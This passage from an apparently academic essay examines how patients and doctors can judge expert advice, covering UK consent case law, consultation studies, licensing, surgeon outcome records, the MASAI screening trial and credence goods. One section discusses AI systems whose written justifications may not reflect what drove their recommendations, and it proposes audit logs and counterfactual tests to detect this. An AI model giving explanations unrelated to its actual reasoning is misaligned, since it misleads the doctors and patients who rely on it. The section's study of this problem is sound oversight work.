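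Earlier case law had made an exception for patients who asked about risks. The Supreme Court objected that the patients who know least need the information most but are least able to ask for it. On that reasoning, the duty would pass the repair test for conventions. But the court also called it a mistake to regard patients as "incapable of understanding medical matters". That is fair, since Mrs Montgomery could certainly have understood a one-in-ten risk of an obstetric emergency, but she could not have checked whether that figure was right for her.

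The duty has limits. A patient may decline to hear about the risks, and a doctor may treat an unconscious patient who needs urgent help. He may also not mention a risk if he reasonably believes that telling the patient would seriously damage her health. She can't challenge his decision to withhold information if she doesn't know he made it. The 1995 Dutch act dealt with this by allowing a doctor to withhold information only after consulting another healthcare provider, so that somebody with medical knowledge examined the decision for her.

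### Who draws up the list

*Montgomery* left open which alternatives count as reasonable. The UK Supreme Court answered this in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Neil McCulloch, aged 39, went into hospital in 2012 with chest pains and nausea, and tests suggested an inflammation of the sac around the heart. A cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, saw him after he was readmitted. He told her he had no chest pain. For that reason, and because the diagnosis was unclear, she did not prescribe an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen. She also did not mention one as an option. He died four days later, after fluid around his heart stopped it from filling.

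Expert witnesses said that some doctors would have prescribed the drug, but that a responsible body of medical opinion supported Dr Labinjoh. The patient's family argued that a court should decide which alternatives were reasonable, taking his values into account. The judges unanimously disagreed and applied the professional practice test, also called the Bolam test.

They illustrated the rule with a condition that has ten possible treatments, each with some responsible medical support. The doctor decides that only four are reasonable for this patient, and a responsible body of medical opinion supports that decision. She need not mention the other six, but she must tell the patient about the four, with their advantages, disadvantages and material risks, and about having no treatment if that is also reasonable.

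The full judgment, reported as *McCulloch v Forth Valley* (2024), goes further. Under British law, a doctor doesn't have to bring up any of the six treatments he has ruled out, even if he knows that other responsible doctors would consider one of them reasonable. Nor does he have to volunteer that those doctors disagree with him, though the patient might think this the most useful thing she could hear, since it would tell her whether other experts agree.

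The court had good reasons for leaving the choice to doctors. A patient with ten options may understand them less well than a patient with four. If judges decided which options were reasonable, doctors could not predict their decisions and might list everything to protect themselves. They would also have to offer treatments they considered clinically unsuitable. These arguments are strong against a duty to list everything but weaker against a duty to mention the one treatment that a known group of colleagues would have offered, which might take a sentence. The family's counsel argued that without such a duty the information might never reach the patient, and that seems right.

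Under *McCulloch*, doctors can't mention only the treatment they prefer, and a court may occasionally reject a professional opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis. But establishing whether a responsible body of opinion supports a doctor's shortlist of treatments requires expert witnesses, and in practice this happens only after something has gone wrong.

The risks a doctor must disclose also depend on the profession, because doctors cannot disclose what the profession doesn't know. In *Duce*, an earlier case that the court relied on, a hysterectomy left a woman with permanent pain from nerve damage. She lost her claim because gynaecologists in 2008 did not understand the risk of such pain well enough for the law to require a warning.

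The patient therefore chooses from a list she cannot check. Suppose that for 85 of 100 patients, the list includes the treatment that would suit them best, and that 80% of those 85 choose it. Then 68 patients get their best treatment. Even perfect help with their preferences could raise that number only to 85, because the other 15 patients' lists leave out their best treatment.

### How doctors steer the choice

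Dr McLellan's evidence in *Montgomery* is an unusually clear example of a doctor steering patients by withholding information. She said her policy was not to tell diabetic patients about shoulder dystocia, because most would then ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was not in their interests. The hospital's expert agreed that most women would ask for one if doctors warned them. The UK Supreme Court used this evidence to conclude that Mrs Montgomery would probably have chosen a caesarean. It held that a doctor who prefers one option should explain why, after making sure that the patient knows the considerations for and against each.

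A doctor can also steer a patient while disclosing everything. Schulz and Rubinelli argue in *Arguing 'for' the Patient* (2015) that informing and persuading are inseparable in a consultation. A doctor who describes a drug's benefits is also making a case for it. If he wants the patient to take it, he will often play down the side effects. Legally, he should present the options fairly, but he usually favours one of them, and as an expert he has reasons to.

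Neutrality is not an obvious remedy. Schulz and Rubinelli cite earlier work arguing that a doctor who admits his bias protects the patient's autonomy better than one who pretends to have none. If the woman's doctor tells her that he favours the blood thinner because he worries more about strokes than bleeds, she can compare his priorities with her own. But if he just spends more time discussing strokes, she may mistake his priorities for medical facts. Schulz and Rubinelli's argument is conceptual, and they leave the question of how doctors actually argue to later research.

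Decision aids, such as leaflets, videos or websites, limit some kinds of steering. Every patient sees the same options in the same words, so the doctor has less room to leave one out. But the people who prepare the aid still choose which treatments to include. A patient who scores well on a test of the aid's content has understood it, but the content may still be inaccurate. A better measure of the aid's value to her is whether her choice fits what she cares about, provided that the aid's figures are accurate.

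Some patients don't want to make the decision at all. Brown and Salmon (2018) argue in *Reconciling the theory and reality of shared decision-making*, based on research on cancer care, that patients are often too shocked or distressed to take part, or lack the technical knowledge, and want somebody they trust to take control. Others want more say than they get. Brown and Salmon therefore want doctors to ask patients for their reasons and to question those that seem unreasonable. For example, a woman might choose to have her breast removed because she thinks taking out more tissue is more likely to save her life. If this is false in her case, she may have a bigger operation for no benefit.

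This proposal reverses the usual direction of checking, and it makes good use of the doctor's expertise, because he can test factual beliefs that the patient can't. It also gives him more power to steer her decision, because he judges which of her reasons are reasonable. Brown and Salmon want the doctor to lead only as much as necessary and to judge a patient's values by her own priorities. But Dr McLellan also believed that she was protecting women from a poor choice. A safer version would have the doctor correct false beliefs about outcomes as firmly as he likes, but be much slower to correct how much a patient minds those outcomes.

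### What patients do with what they hear

Recordings of real consultations give some idea of how patients use options and reasons. For *I'm not the doctor; I'm just the patient*, Lian, Nettleton and colleagues (2022) drew on 212 consultations with general practitioners in and around Bristol from 2014 and 2015. They selected 22 in which patients were particularly active and analysed the transcripts in detail.

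Even these patients suggested treatments cautiously. They made about three times as many indirect suggestions as direct ones, with phrases such as "I wonder whether". They opposed treatments more often than they proposed them, and more bluntly. One woman in her mid-eighties turned down counselling, statins and medication for her mood, and cited a pharmacist friend. Patients who objected often explained why, and their reasons revealed their values. One mentioned a drug's effect on libido, and another disliked taking any drug that wasn't absolutely necessary.

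When it was time to decide, the patients usually deferred to the doctor. Lian and colleagues chose the most assertive patients, so deference is probably at least as common among less assertive ones. The study suggests that a patient's objections shape the decision more than her final "yes", which may show only that she has run out of questions. It doesn't show whether the patients were wrong to defer, since someone who explains what she cares about and then follows the doctor's advice may be dividing the work sensibly.

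Patients also cite outside sources when discussing treatment. In *'My cousin said to me . . .'* (2023), the same researchers examined 42 consultations from the same archive, again favouring active patients. In 24 of them, patients referred to sources such as a friend, another health professional or a television programme. They did so more often to argue against a treatment than for one. Lian and colleagues interpret this as a way to disagree without challenging the doctor's authority, because the patient attributes the objection to someone else.

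The two studies share an archive and some conversations, so they don't independently confirm each other. Both are also close readings of small samples and cannot show how often such things happen in general practice.

Repeating a third party's suggestion can be a rough way of asking whether other experts agree. One woman with worsening back pain told her doctor that a friend had suggested a low dose of thyroxine, a drug for an underactive thyroid. The doctor called this a difficult question but eventually offered blood tests. The results were abnormal, and the woman was offered the drug. She could not have judged the medical case herself, and presumably neither could her friend, but her question was useful because it prompted someone who could to test for a problem.

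The duty to give options and reasons doesn't always work. A man with long-standing bowel trouble had seen on television that some doctors look hard for an allergy before diagnosing irritable bowel syndrome. His doctor offered to refer him to a dietician, but did not offer an allergy test or explain why not. The doctor may have had an excellent reason but never stated it, so the patient could not repeat it to anyone who might have found a fault in it.

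### Reasons from an AI system

The doctor whose AI system recommends withholding the blood thinner is in a similar position to these patients, although he knows more medicine. Suppose the system's output lists the woman's age, her falls and her poor kidney function as reasons. He can judge whether these are good medical reasons to withhold the drug, but not whether they reflect how the system reached its recommendation.

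In *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, Seck (2026) argues that an institution needs a record of the reasoning as it occurred, and that a summary written afterwards is no substitute. He proposes a system called Cognitive Core, which divides a decision into nine types of step, including retrieving evidence, checking a case against explicit rules, and challenging the provisional conclusion. The software logs the output of every step as it happens and links the entries cryptographically, so that any later alteration leaves a trace.

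The doctor could use such a log to check whether the system retrieved the woman's latest kidney test, and discount the recommendation if it did not. But a language model writes much of the log, including a short justification when it assigns the case to a category. Even if the log is tamper-proof, it proves only that the model wrote that justification at that step. The justification may not describe what led the model to choose the category.

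| What the doctor sees | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A log of the system's steps | Which records it retrieved and which rules it applied | Why the model reached its conclusion at each step |
| Reasoning the model wrote before its answer | What it wrote on the way to the answer | Whether the answer depended on that text, or on something it left out |
| An explanation the model wrote after its answer | Whether there is a respectable case for the answer | Whether that case had anything to do with the answer |

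Seck tested Cognitive Core on eleven appeals against insurers that had refused to approve a treatment. He reports that it decided ten correctly, compared with six and five for two simpler ways of prompting a language model. The simpler methods made five or six errors that no human would have had a chance to review, while Cognitive Core sent its mistakes to a person before acting. This is weak evidence because Seck designed both the system and the test, eleven cases are very few, and he describes two cases that Cognitive Core got wrong, which seems inconsistent with ten correct decisions. The test also did not check whether the system's stated reasons were its real ones.

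Seck also cites a larger study by Gu and colleagues, who examined 3,600 medical cases in which several AI agents worked together. In one recurring failure, important evidence came up early in the discussion but was missing from the final decision. A doctor who read only the final explanation would not know that the agents had discussed it.

To test whether a system's stated reasons reflect what led to its recommendation, a hospital can change one fact and run the case again. If the system cites the woman's falls, the hospital can delete them from the record. A changed recommendation is evidence that the falls mattered, but an unchanged one is harder to interpret, because her age and kidney function might have been enough to produce the same recommendation.

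A more revealing test is to add something that shouldn't matter. The hospital could insert a note that a senior colleague is also inclined to withhold the drug. Suppose the note changes the recommendation in 30 of 100 cases, and the written reasoning mentions it in 10 of those 30. Then the reasoning omits the note's influence in two-thirds of the cases it changed. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, the hospital would have to run each version several times. It would also learn only about the influences it thought to test.

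A court could not rerun Dr McLellan's consultations with one fact changed, so it had to rely on her testimony about her policy and compare it with what another expert said. People can also give reasons after the fact that had little to do with what they did. In this respect an AI system is easier to examine than a doctor, but an individual doctor busy with patients won't carry out the tests, so somebody else with access to the system would have to.

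### When explanations help people reject wrong advice

Even entirely honest explanations from the system could do harm if they made its wrong advice as convincing as its right advice. Brown and Salmon cite evidence that patients are more willing to consider a doctor's view if he supports it with logical arguments based on evidence. This helps patients if poor advice usually comes with a poor argument, but a language model can write a fluent and orderly argument for right or wrong advice.

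Average results can hide this problem. A hypothetical system gives the right recommendation in 80 of 100 cases. Each case has only two options, so a doctor who rejects wrong advice makes the right decision. The figures below are invented.

| What the doctor receives | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation alone | 60 | 10 | 70 |
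| An explanation that persuades him equally in every case | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| An explanation that helps him find errors | 72 | 14 | 86 |

The persuasive explanation raises the number of right decisions from 70 to 74, which would look like a success in a study that reported only the average. But the doctor now accepts nine in ten recommendations whether they are right or wrong, so his acceptance is no evidence of their quality. He would have made 80 right decisions by accepting every recommendation. Only the explanation in the last row leads to more than 80, because it makes him three times as likely to accept right advice as wrong advice.

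An experiment on explanations therefore has to include cases where the advice is wrong and report them separately. It also has to compare people who see the explanation with people who see only the recommendation, since some people would reject the wrong advice even without an explanation. The same design would work for doctors' explanations to patients, although giving real patients wrong advice on purpose would be unethical.

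### When reasons help someone who cannot assess them

Reasons are most useful to a layperson if they contain something she can check. If a doctor says a blood thinner is safe for her because she is steady on her feet, she can tell him that she fell twice last winter. Likewise, if an AI system's explanation refers to a previous brain haemorrhage, the doctor may know that the patient never had one. Such an error is worth finding even if the system wrote the explanation after reaching its conclusion, because the doctor can correct the record and run the case again.

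General reasons give the patient much less to evaluate. "The benefits outweigh the risks" fits almost any patient and any drug, and it depends on a value of *k* that nobody has stated. A doctor who says "I expect this to prevent more strokes than it causes serious bleeds, and I regard a stroke as three times worse" separates the prediction, which she must take on trust, from the value judgment, which she can reject. The UK Supreme Court was right that bombarding a patient with technical information doesn't fulfil the duty, but the remedy is to give fewer and more specific reasons.

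A patient can also use reasons that she doesn't understand by taking them to somebody who does. Her pharmacist may notice that one of the reasons doesn't account for another drug she takes. A second cardiologist can disagree more precisely with a stated reason than with a bare recommendation. For this to work, the doctor has to record the reasons before anyone knows how the treatment turned out, or he could adjust them to fit the result. Under the 2019 Dutch amendment, a patient can ask for the information about her treatment in writing or electronically, which makes it easier to show to someone else.

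Most patients never ask anyone else to review their doctor's reasons. Writing the reasons down may still protect patients if the doctor thinks more carefully because a colleague or a judge might one day read them. He has little incentive to take this care if nobody ever reads them, and an AI system's developer has even less if doctors see the system's explanations but never test them against its behavior.

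## Licences, specialist training and records of results

A patient who cannot judge her doctor's reasoning can still look for evidence that he is good at his job. Licensing bodies and specialist boards provide some of this evidence by testing doctors before she meets them. Records of results provide more, since counting how many of a surgeon's patients died doesn't require following his reasoning.

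### What a licence certifies

A medical licence certifies that a doctor has finished the required training, passed the examinations and given the licensing body no reason to stop them from practising. In Britain, the General Medical Council (GMC) licenses doctors, who usually have to renew their licence every five years. The GMC's *Revalidation* requires them to show that their knowledge is up to date, that they are fit to practise and that they provide a good level of care.

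Doctors revalidate mainly through yearly appraisals. A senior doctor called the responsible officer then makes a recommendation to the General Medical Council (GMC). According to NHS England's *What is revalidation?*, the recommendation is based on five years of appraisals and on the organisation's own information. Doctors without a responsible officer must also sit an assessment every five years, according to the GMC's *What is revalidation?*. Most doctors have a responsible officer, so they can keep their licences without another examination.

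The Netherlands relies more on experience. According to the BIG-register, the official Dutch register of health professionals, doctors re-register every five years by showing that they have worked enough hours or by obtaining a certificate. Those with too few hours have to pass a refresher and test programme, described in *Re-registration in BIG-register* by the NFU, the federation of Dutch university medical centres. According to *Registering as a healthcare professional*, anyone who re-registers too late is no longer allowed to practise. The hours requirement confirms that a doctor is active, but a doctor who has made the same mistake for five years can still meet it.

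A licence also covers far more than any one doctor does well. Specialist registration narrows this only to a field as broad as cardiology, within which doctors largely have to judge their own limits. The Dutch medical association's code of conduct (KNMG, 2022) requires them to stay within their own knowledge and ability. The code is self-regulation, though disciplinary courts often refer to it. This rule can fail because a doctor who knows too little about clotting may also know too little to recognise the gap.

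A licence guarantees only a minimum standard, because examiners set a pass mark. The doctor who barely passed and the one who came top receive the same licence. A licence also doesn't guarantee that any particular decision is sound. If the doctor treating the woman with the irregular heartbeat confused her kidney test with another patient's, his licence would still be valid.

### Arrow's explanation of licensing

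The economist Kenneth Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and Medical Care*, explained licensing as a response to patients' inability to judge quality. People are rarely severely ill, so they have few chances to learn from experience, and recovery is hard to predict. The doctor also knows far more than the patient about what a treatment is likely to do, and both know it. A car buyer may not know how the car was made but can judge how useful it will be nearly as well as the maker can. Patients often cannot judge an operation this way, which is why economists now call such services credence goods.

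Arrow then imagines an insurance policy that pays out whenever treatment fails to help. A patient with this policy could ignore the gap between her knowledge and the doctor's, because she would in effect pay only for results. Nobody sells such a policy, so she wants another guarantee that the doctor is using his knowledge to her advantage. She trusts doctors partly because society expects them to put the patient's welfare before their own income. In Arrow's words, the patient "replaces direct observation by generalized belief in the ability of the physician". Strict requirements for entering the profession support this belief by reducing her uncertainty about the quality of her care.

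Licensing also makes doctors scarcer, and therefore better paid. Arrow reports that Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets used data from before the Second World War to argue that restricted entry could explain doctors' higher incomes. Arrow considers their calculations tenuous. He grants that existing doctors benefit from keeping others out, but thinks the public would not have supported the restriction without a deeper reason.

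Both explanations can be true. Patients may want a guarantee of quality, and doctors may use that demand to set the bar higher than patients need. Arrow observes that the law reserves for doctors some tasks that need only a small fraction of their training, and suggests that immunisation centres might manage without doctors. A rule that keeps competent nurses from giving injections does not make up for anything the patient lacks, so it would fail Snoeck Henkemans and Wagemans's repair test. Arrow's argument explains why people want licensing but does not show that it works. A commentary on the economics website Econlib points out that he never claimed such institutions had succeeded, and that he thought some made matters worse.

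A state could instead certify good doctors and let anyone practise. Arrow thinks the choice between licensing and certification should depend on how hard it is for people to choose unaided and how much harm their mistakes do. Certification keeps cheaper advisers available, but it protects only patients who know what the certificate means. That drawback seems acceptable for a haircut but serious for heart surgery. Most countries now use both, with a compulsory licence for practising medicine and further certificates for the specialties.

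Arrow also considered graded licences, each permitting only some medical activities. He thought that the all-or-nothing licence might demand too little for complicated specialist treatment and too much for minor skills, but that grades would be harder to enforce. In a footnote he reported a more damaging remark by the economist Reuben Kessel, that entry requirements guarantee training but not continued good performance as medicine changes.

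### Whether qualifications predict results

Doctors who do well in examinations seem to have slightly better patient outcomes. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 newly trained American hospital doctors through about 455,000 admissions of mostly elderly patients. After adjusting for how ill the patients were and for differences between hospitals, they found that deaths within seven days were 8% lower among patients of doctors in the top quarter on the specialist certifying examination than among patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. Since 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, that is about three fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions.

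The same study found that the ratings doctors received at the end of their specialist training predicted none of the outcomes, including deaths, readmissions and length of stay. The estimate for deaths was too imprecise to rule out a benefit of up to 5%, so the ratings may have had some value that the study did not detect. Still, if experienced supervisors could not pick out the doctors whose patients would do better, a patient is unlikely to do so from one appointment.

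A second American study found a similar result for the licensing examination. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, analysed records of 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania hospitals with one of five conditions, such as heart failure or stroke. Patients whose doctor scored one standard deviation higher had 6% lower odds of dying in hospital. Some of the researchers work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which has an interest in showing that the examination matters, but the result is consistent with the independent findings of Gray and colleagues.

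After taking examination scores and other factors into account, Abulela and colleagues also estimated that the odds of death were about 13% lower with certified specialists, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The lack of a statistically significant difference is therefore only weak evidence against certification. Older studies have had mixed results. According to the review *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, one study of heart attacks found that certified doctors gave the recommended drugs more often but lost as many patients as other doctors, while another found that they lost fewer.

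In the Pennsylvania data, patients of doctors from foreign medical schools had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates. The difference may reflect how hard it is for foreign graduates to get a post in the United States, and it doesn't show that foreign schools teach better. Even so, an American degree would have been a poor guide for patients choosing a doctor.

None of these studies tests the licence directly, because every doctor in them had one. Comparing good and mediocre scores among people who passed cannot show how many deaths the examination prevents by keeping out those who failed. That benefit could be large, since the worst candidates never treat anybody.

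The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) used to certify specialists for life, but doctors who first certified from 1990 onwards had to requalify every ten years. *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014) used this change as a natural experiment, comparing doctors certified in 1991, who had to requalify in 2001, with doctors certified in 1989, who did not. Hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented rose by almost the same amount in both groups. Costs per patient grew by $167 a year less among the doctors who had to requalify, but this small saving is not evidence that their patients were healthier.

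Hayes, Jackson and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between doctors with lifetime certificates and those with expiring ones on ten measures of care, such as blood pressure control (*Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*). Their study included only 105 doctors, 34 of them with lifetime certificates, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

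Continuing tests may nevertheless identify the more knowledgeable doctors. ABIM (2025) reports a study of more than 260,000 admissions in which patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter on its newer, continuing assessment were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of lower-scoring doctors at the same hospital. This is consistent with the disappointing results on renewal, because a test can measure what doctors know without teaching them anything. Patients benefit from the scores only if somebody acts on them, and patients themselves usually learn only that their doctor passed.

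Japanese surgery provides some evidence that specialist certificates with demanding requirements are associated with better results. *Outcome research on esophagectomy analyzed using nationwide databases in Japan* reports that the death rate after operations to remove the gullet was 1.7% for patients of certified specialists and 2.2% for patients of other surgeons. *Comparative study of the short-term outcomes of gastric cancer surgery* found that the death rate after whole-stomach removal for cancer was 0.7% in hospitals with the higher grade of certificate and 2.2% in hospitals with none. Complications were no less common in the certified hospitals. These hospitals may have been better at rescuing patients who developed complications, or their patients may have been stronger to begin with.

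Such gaps may have causes other than certification. *Trends in the Outcomes of Advanced Hepatobiliary‐Pancreatic Surgery* tracked deaths after major liver and pancreas operations in Japan. By 2020, the adjusted odds of a patient dying under an uncertified surgeon were a third lower than in 2014. For certified surgeons, the odds in 2020 were about half the 2014 level for uncertified surgeons. Since results improved even without certification, something else was clearly improving surgery for both groups.

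### Judging a surgeon by results

A patient might do better to judge a surgeon by how previous patients fared than by certificates. Goldman put most of his hope in such track records, and in 2013 the English health service began to publish death rates for individual surgeons. These rates are hard to interpret because deaths are rare and surgeons do not operate very often.

Suppose that 2% of patients should die after a certain operation, and a particular surgeon loses 4%. The hospital wants a test that raises a false alarm about an average surgeon no more than 5% of the time and catches this one 80% of the time. The number of operations it needs is roughly

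n = [1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.04 × 0.96)]² / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 390

The 1.645 sets the rate of false alarms, and the 0.84 sets the chance of catching the bad surgeon. In 390 operations, an average surgeon would lose about eight patients and the bad one about sixteen, and the alarm would go off at around thirteen deaths. A surgeon who does 50 of these operations a year needs nearly eight years to do 390. By then, the patients whom a warning would have helped have had their operations, and the surgeon may have improved, declined or retired.

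Real surgeons' records are usually much shorter than this. In *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016) calculated how likely the published British figures were to reveal a dangerous surgeon.

| Operation | Usual death rate | Typical number per surgeon in the published data | Chance of detecting a dangerous surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of colon cancer | 3.0% within 90 days | 55 | About 20% if his rate is three times the usual one |
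| Removal of gullet or stomach cancer | 2.4% within 30 days | 23 | Under 20% if it is four times the usual one |
| Hip replacement | 0.4% within 90 days | 48 | Under 20% if it is five times the usual one |
| Removal of the thyroid | 0.08% in hospital | 69 | Under 20% if it is five times the usual one |

A thyroid surgeon would probably not do enough operations in a whole career to give a good chance of detecting even a fivefold increase in the death rate. Harrison and colleagues conclude that results within the expected range do not show that a surgeon is acceptable. Across the six procedures they studied, all but one surgeon had published results within that range.

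Such a clearance gives a patient little evidence that her surgeon is safe. In the colon cancer data, about 97.5% of average surgeons would avoid a warning, but so would about 80% of those with triple the usual death rate, so Goldman's ratio is only 1.2. A patient who was 90% sure that her surgeon was average rather than dangerous should be about 92% sure after the clearance.

A warning is not conclusive either. Harrison and colleagues counted 742 colon surgeons. If 20 of them had triple the usual death rate, the test would catch about four and also flag about 18 average surgeons who had been unlucky. A stricter threshold would flag fewer unlucky surgeons but miss more of the dangerous ones.

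Even a long record can mislead if surgeons treat different kinds of patients, which statisticians call a difference in case mix. Suppose that 1% of low-risk patients and 6% of high-risk patients die under any competent surgeon. A surgeon with 20% high-risk patients will have an overall death rate of 2%, and an equally good surgeon with 60% high-risk patients will have a rate of 4%. Analysts can correct for this by comparing each surgeon's deaths with the number they would expect from the patients' ages and illnesses. However, they can correct only for recorded information, and a surgeon often notices that a patient is frail long before the record shows it.

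Publishing the figures also gives the second surgeon a reason to turn high-risk patients away, because doing so could halve his death rate without making him any better at operating. Some of those patients would be right to accept a 6% risk of dying in surgery, because their disease would probably kill them without it. Correcting the figures for case mix weakens this incentive if the surgeon trusts the correction.

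Harrison and colleagues recommend tracking outcomes that are more common than death, such as complications and how well patients function afterwards, and analysing rare events mainly by hospital. A hospital has far more cases than any one surgeon, and may also have more effect on the patient's outcome. In the Pennsylvania study, about 12% of the variation in deaths was between hospitals and only 5% between doctors, although these figures came before any adjustment for how ill the patients were.

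### Records and clearance of AI systems

An AI system can accumulate cases much faster than a surgeon. If it reads 1,000 scans a day, it passes 390 before the end of the morning, and every hospital that runs the same version adds to the same record. But somebody has to establish what was wrong with each patient, and that can take far longer. If the system wrongly marks a scan as clear, the mistake may not be discovered until a tumour appears a year later.

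A record of results also applies only to the version of the software that produced it. A developer can replace the software overnight in every hospital that uses it, and the new version may be better on average but worse at something the old one did well. Before they switch, hospitals can run the new version on thousands of old cases whose outcomes they already know, which they can't do with a surgeon.

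Old cases are a poor guide if the patients change. A system can become less accurate over time although nobody has altered it, for example because a hospital has bought new scanners. Engineers call this performance drift. Moving the system to a new group of patients can have the same effect at once. Suppose that it detects a disease in 90% of the people who have it and wrongly reports it in 10% of those who don't. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, 90% of its positive results are right. In a general practice where 5% have it, only 32% are right. A doctor who learned to trust the system in the clinic would be wrong to trust its positive results as much in the practice.

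Regulators check medical AI systems before doctors can use them, but clearance resembles a licensing examination more than a record of results. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most such devices through a route called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. For software that reads scans, the evidence often comes from stored images with a known diagnosis. The manufacturer does not usually have to show that patients fare better when doctors use the device. A significant change to the software normally requires a new clearance, unless the FDA has approved a plan for that change in advance.

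Good results on stored data do not guarantee that a system will be useful in a clinic. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026) observe in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* that many systems in their field do well in experiments and retrospective tests, but few achieve lasting clinical use, partly because hospitals' data vary and the medical evidence keeps changing.

Genetics also has a rule that limits how much an AI system's output may count. Under the standards that American geneticists use to decide whether a genetic variant causes disease, a computer prediction is only supporting evidence. Strong evidence of the variant's biological effect requires a validated laboratory experiment. The rule resembles the graded licence that Arrow considered, because it lets the system contribute to a conclusion but not settle it. This approach is attractive wherever a better test exists,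 but it offers little help to a doctor who must decide about a blood thinner today.

### The MASAI trial

Breast cancer screening in Sweden provides an unusually good test of relying on an AI system based on its results. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). In the MASAI trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University.

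*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual double reading. They then counted the women who developed interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years. These cancers are a good measure of what the readers missed, although some only start to grow after the scan.

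| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was mainly designed to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse than reading by two radiologists. The researchers decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met this criterion. It did not show that the system reduces interval cancers, since a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) nevertheless presents the 12% as an established reduction.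 The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89, but Gommers and colleagues report this difference only descriptively.

The gain in sensitivity is better supported, but its value to patients is harder to judge. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites earlier trial results in which, with AI, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening found 29% more cancers. The final percentages imply that screening detected about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76. But the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced within two years. For some women, early detection may have made treatment easier or saved their lives, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have troubled them. It would take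 much longer follow-up to tell how many were treated unnecessarily.

Even with these reservations, the trial justifies a kind of reliance on the system that inspecting its decisions could not. A radiologist cannot tell from a mammogram whether the system was right to send it to one reader, and no explanation of the score could have shown that the whole arrangement would miss no more cancers than two radiologists do. Random assignment also deals with case mix, because neither the system nor the radiologists could choose their patients.

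The evidence supports the arrangement as a whole, including the radiologists who still read every scan. We can learn little from it about the system working alone, or about a later version with a different scoring method. It was also slow and expensive to collect. Fewer than two in every 1,000 women had an interval cancer, so the trial had to be very large, and the results appeared more than three years after the last woman joined, which is long enough for a developer to release several new versions.

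### The individual case

The doctor whose AI system recommends withholding the blood thinner would need a different record from the one MASAI produced. Doctors can usually find out later whether a woman had breast cancer, but they cannot tell from one patient's outcome whether advice about a blood thinner was right. Researchers would have to compare patients whose doctors used the system with similar patients whose doctors did not, preferably assigning patients to the two groups at random.

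Suppose they did this and found that the system's advice was best for 90% of patients. That average could combine 92% for patients who haven't fallen recently with only 60% for the one in twenty who have. The patient has fallen twice, so 60% is a better estimate than 90% of the chance that the system is right about her.

He could ask for results from patients more like her, but the narrower the group, the fewer cases it contains. If 390 cases are enough to detect a doubled error rate in patients generally, it takes 39,000 cases to find 390 from a group that makes up one in a hundred patients. An AI system can reach such numbers and a surgeon cannot, so its developer has less excuse for publishing only an average. Even then, no group is exactly like her, so the doctor has to decide whether her age, her falls or her kidneys matter most, which takes some of the medical reasoning that the record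 was supposed to replace.

He may also know something that isn't in her file, such as that she fell because of a loose carpet she has since thrown out. This could be a good reason to overrule a system with an excellent record. But doctors can find a special circumstance in almost any patient's case, so a hospital would have to measure how often they are right when they overrule the system for such reasons.

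## Conflicts of interest, payment and liability

A surgeon with an excellent record can recommend an operation that his patient doesn't need because he earns more by operating. His licence and death rate wouldn't reveal this, and the patient would probably recover and be grateful. A layperson therefore has to ask whether her adviser is honest as well as competent. Payment arrangements, duties of loyalty, rules on disclosing interests and the threat of damages can all help with the question of honesty.

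### Three ways to cheat

Medical treatment is a credence good, a service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was the one she needed. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes three ways a seller can exploit this. The seller can undertreat, by providing a service that doesn't solve the buyer's problem, overtreat, by providing a more expensive service than the problem calls for, or overcharge, by billing for a service he never provided.

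A patient whose pain persists may suspect undertreatment. Patients can detect overcharging without medical knowledge if they have a reliable record of what the doctor did. Overtreatment is the hardest to detect, because a patient who would have recovered with a cheap treatment usually recovers with an expensive one too. The woman deciding about a blood thinner is worse off than most buyers in this theory, because she can't tell whether the drug worked.

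### Prices that remove the motive

Dulleck and colleagues analyse a simple market. Every buyer has either a minor or a major problem, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. A cure is worth 10 to her. The minor treatment costs the seller 2 and cures only minor problems, while the major treatment costs 6 and cures both kinds. The seller announces a price for each treatment, the buyer decides whether to trade, and the seller learns which treatment she needs only after she has agreed. Anyone who doesn't trade gets 1.6.

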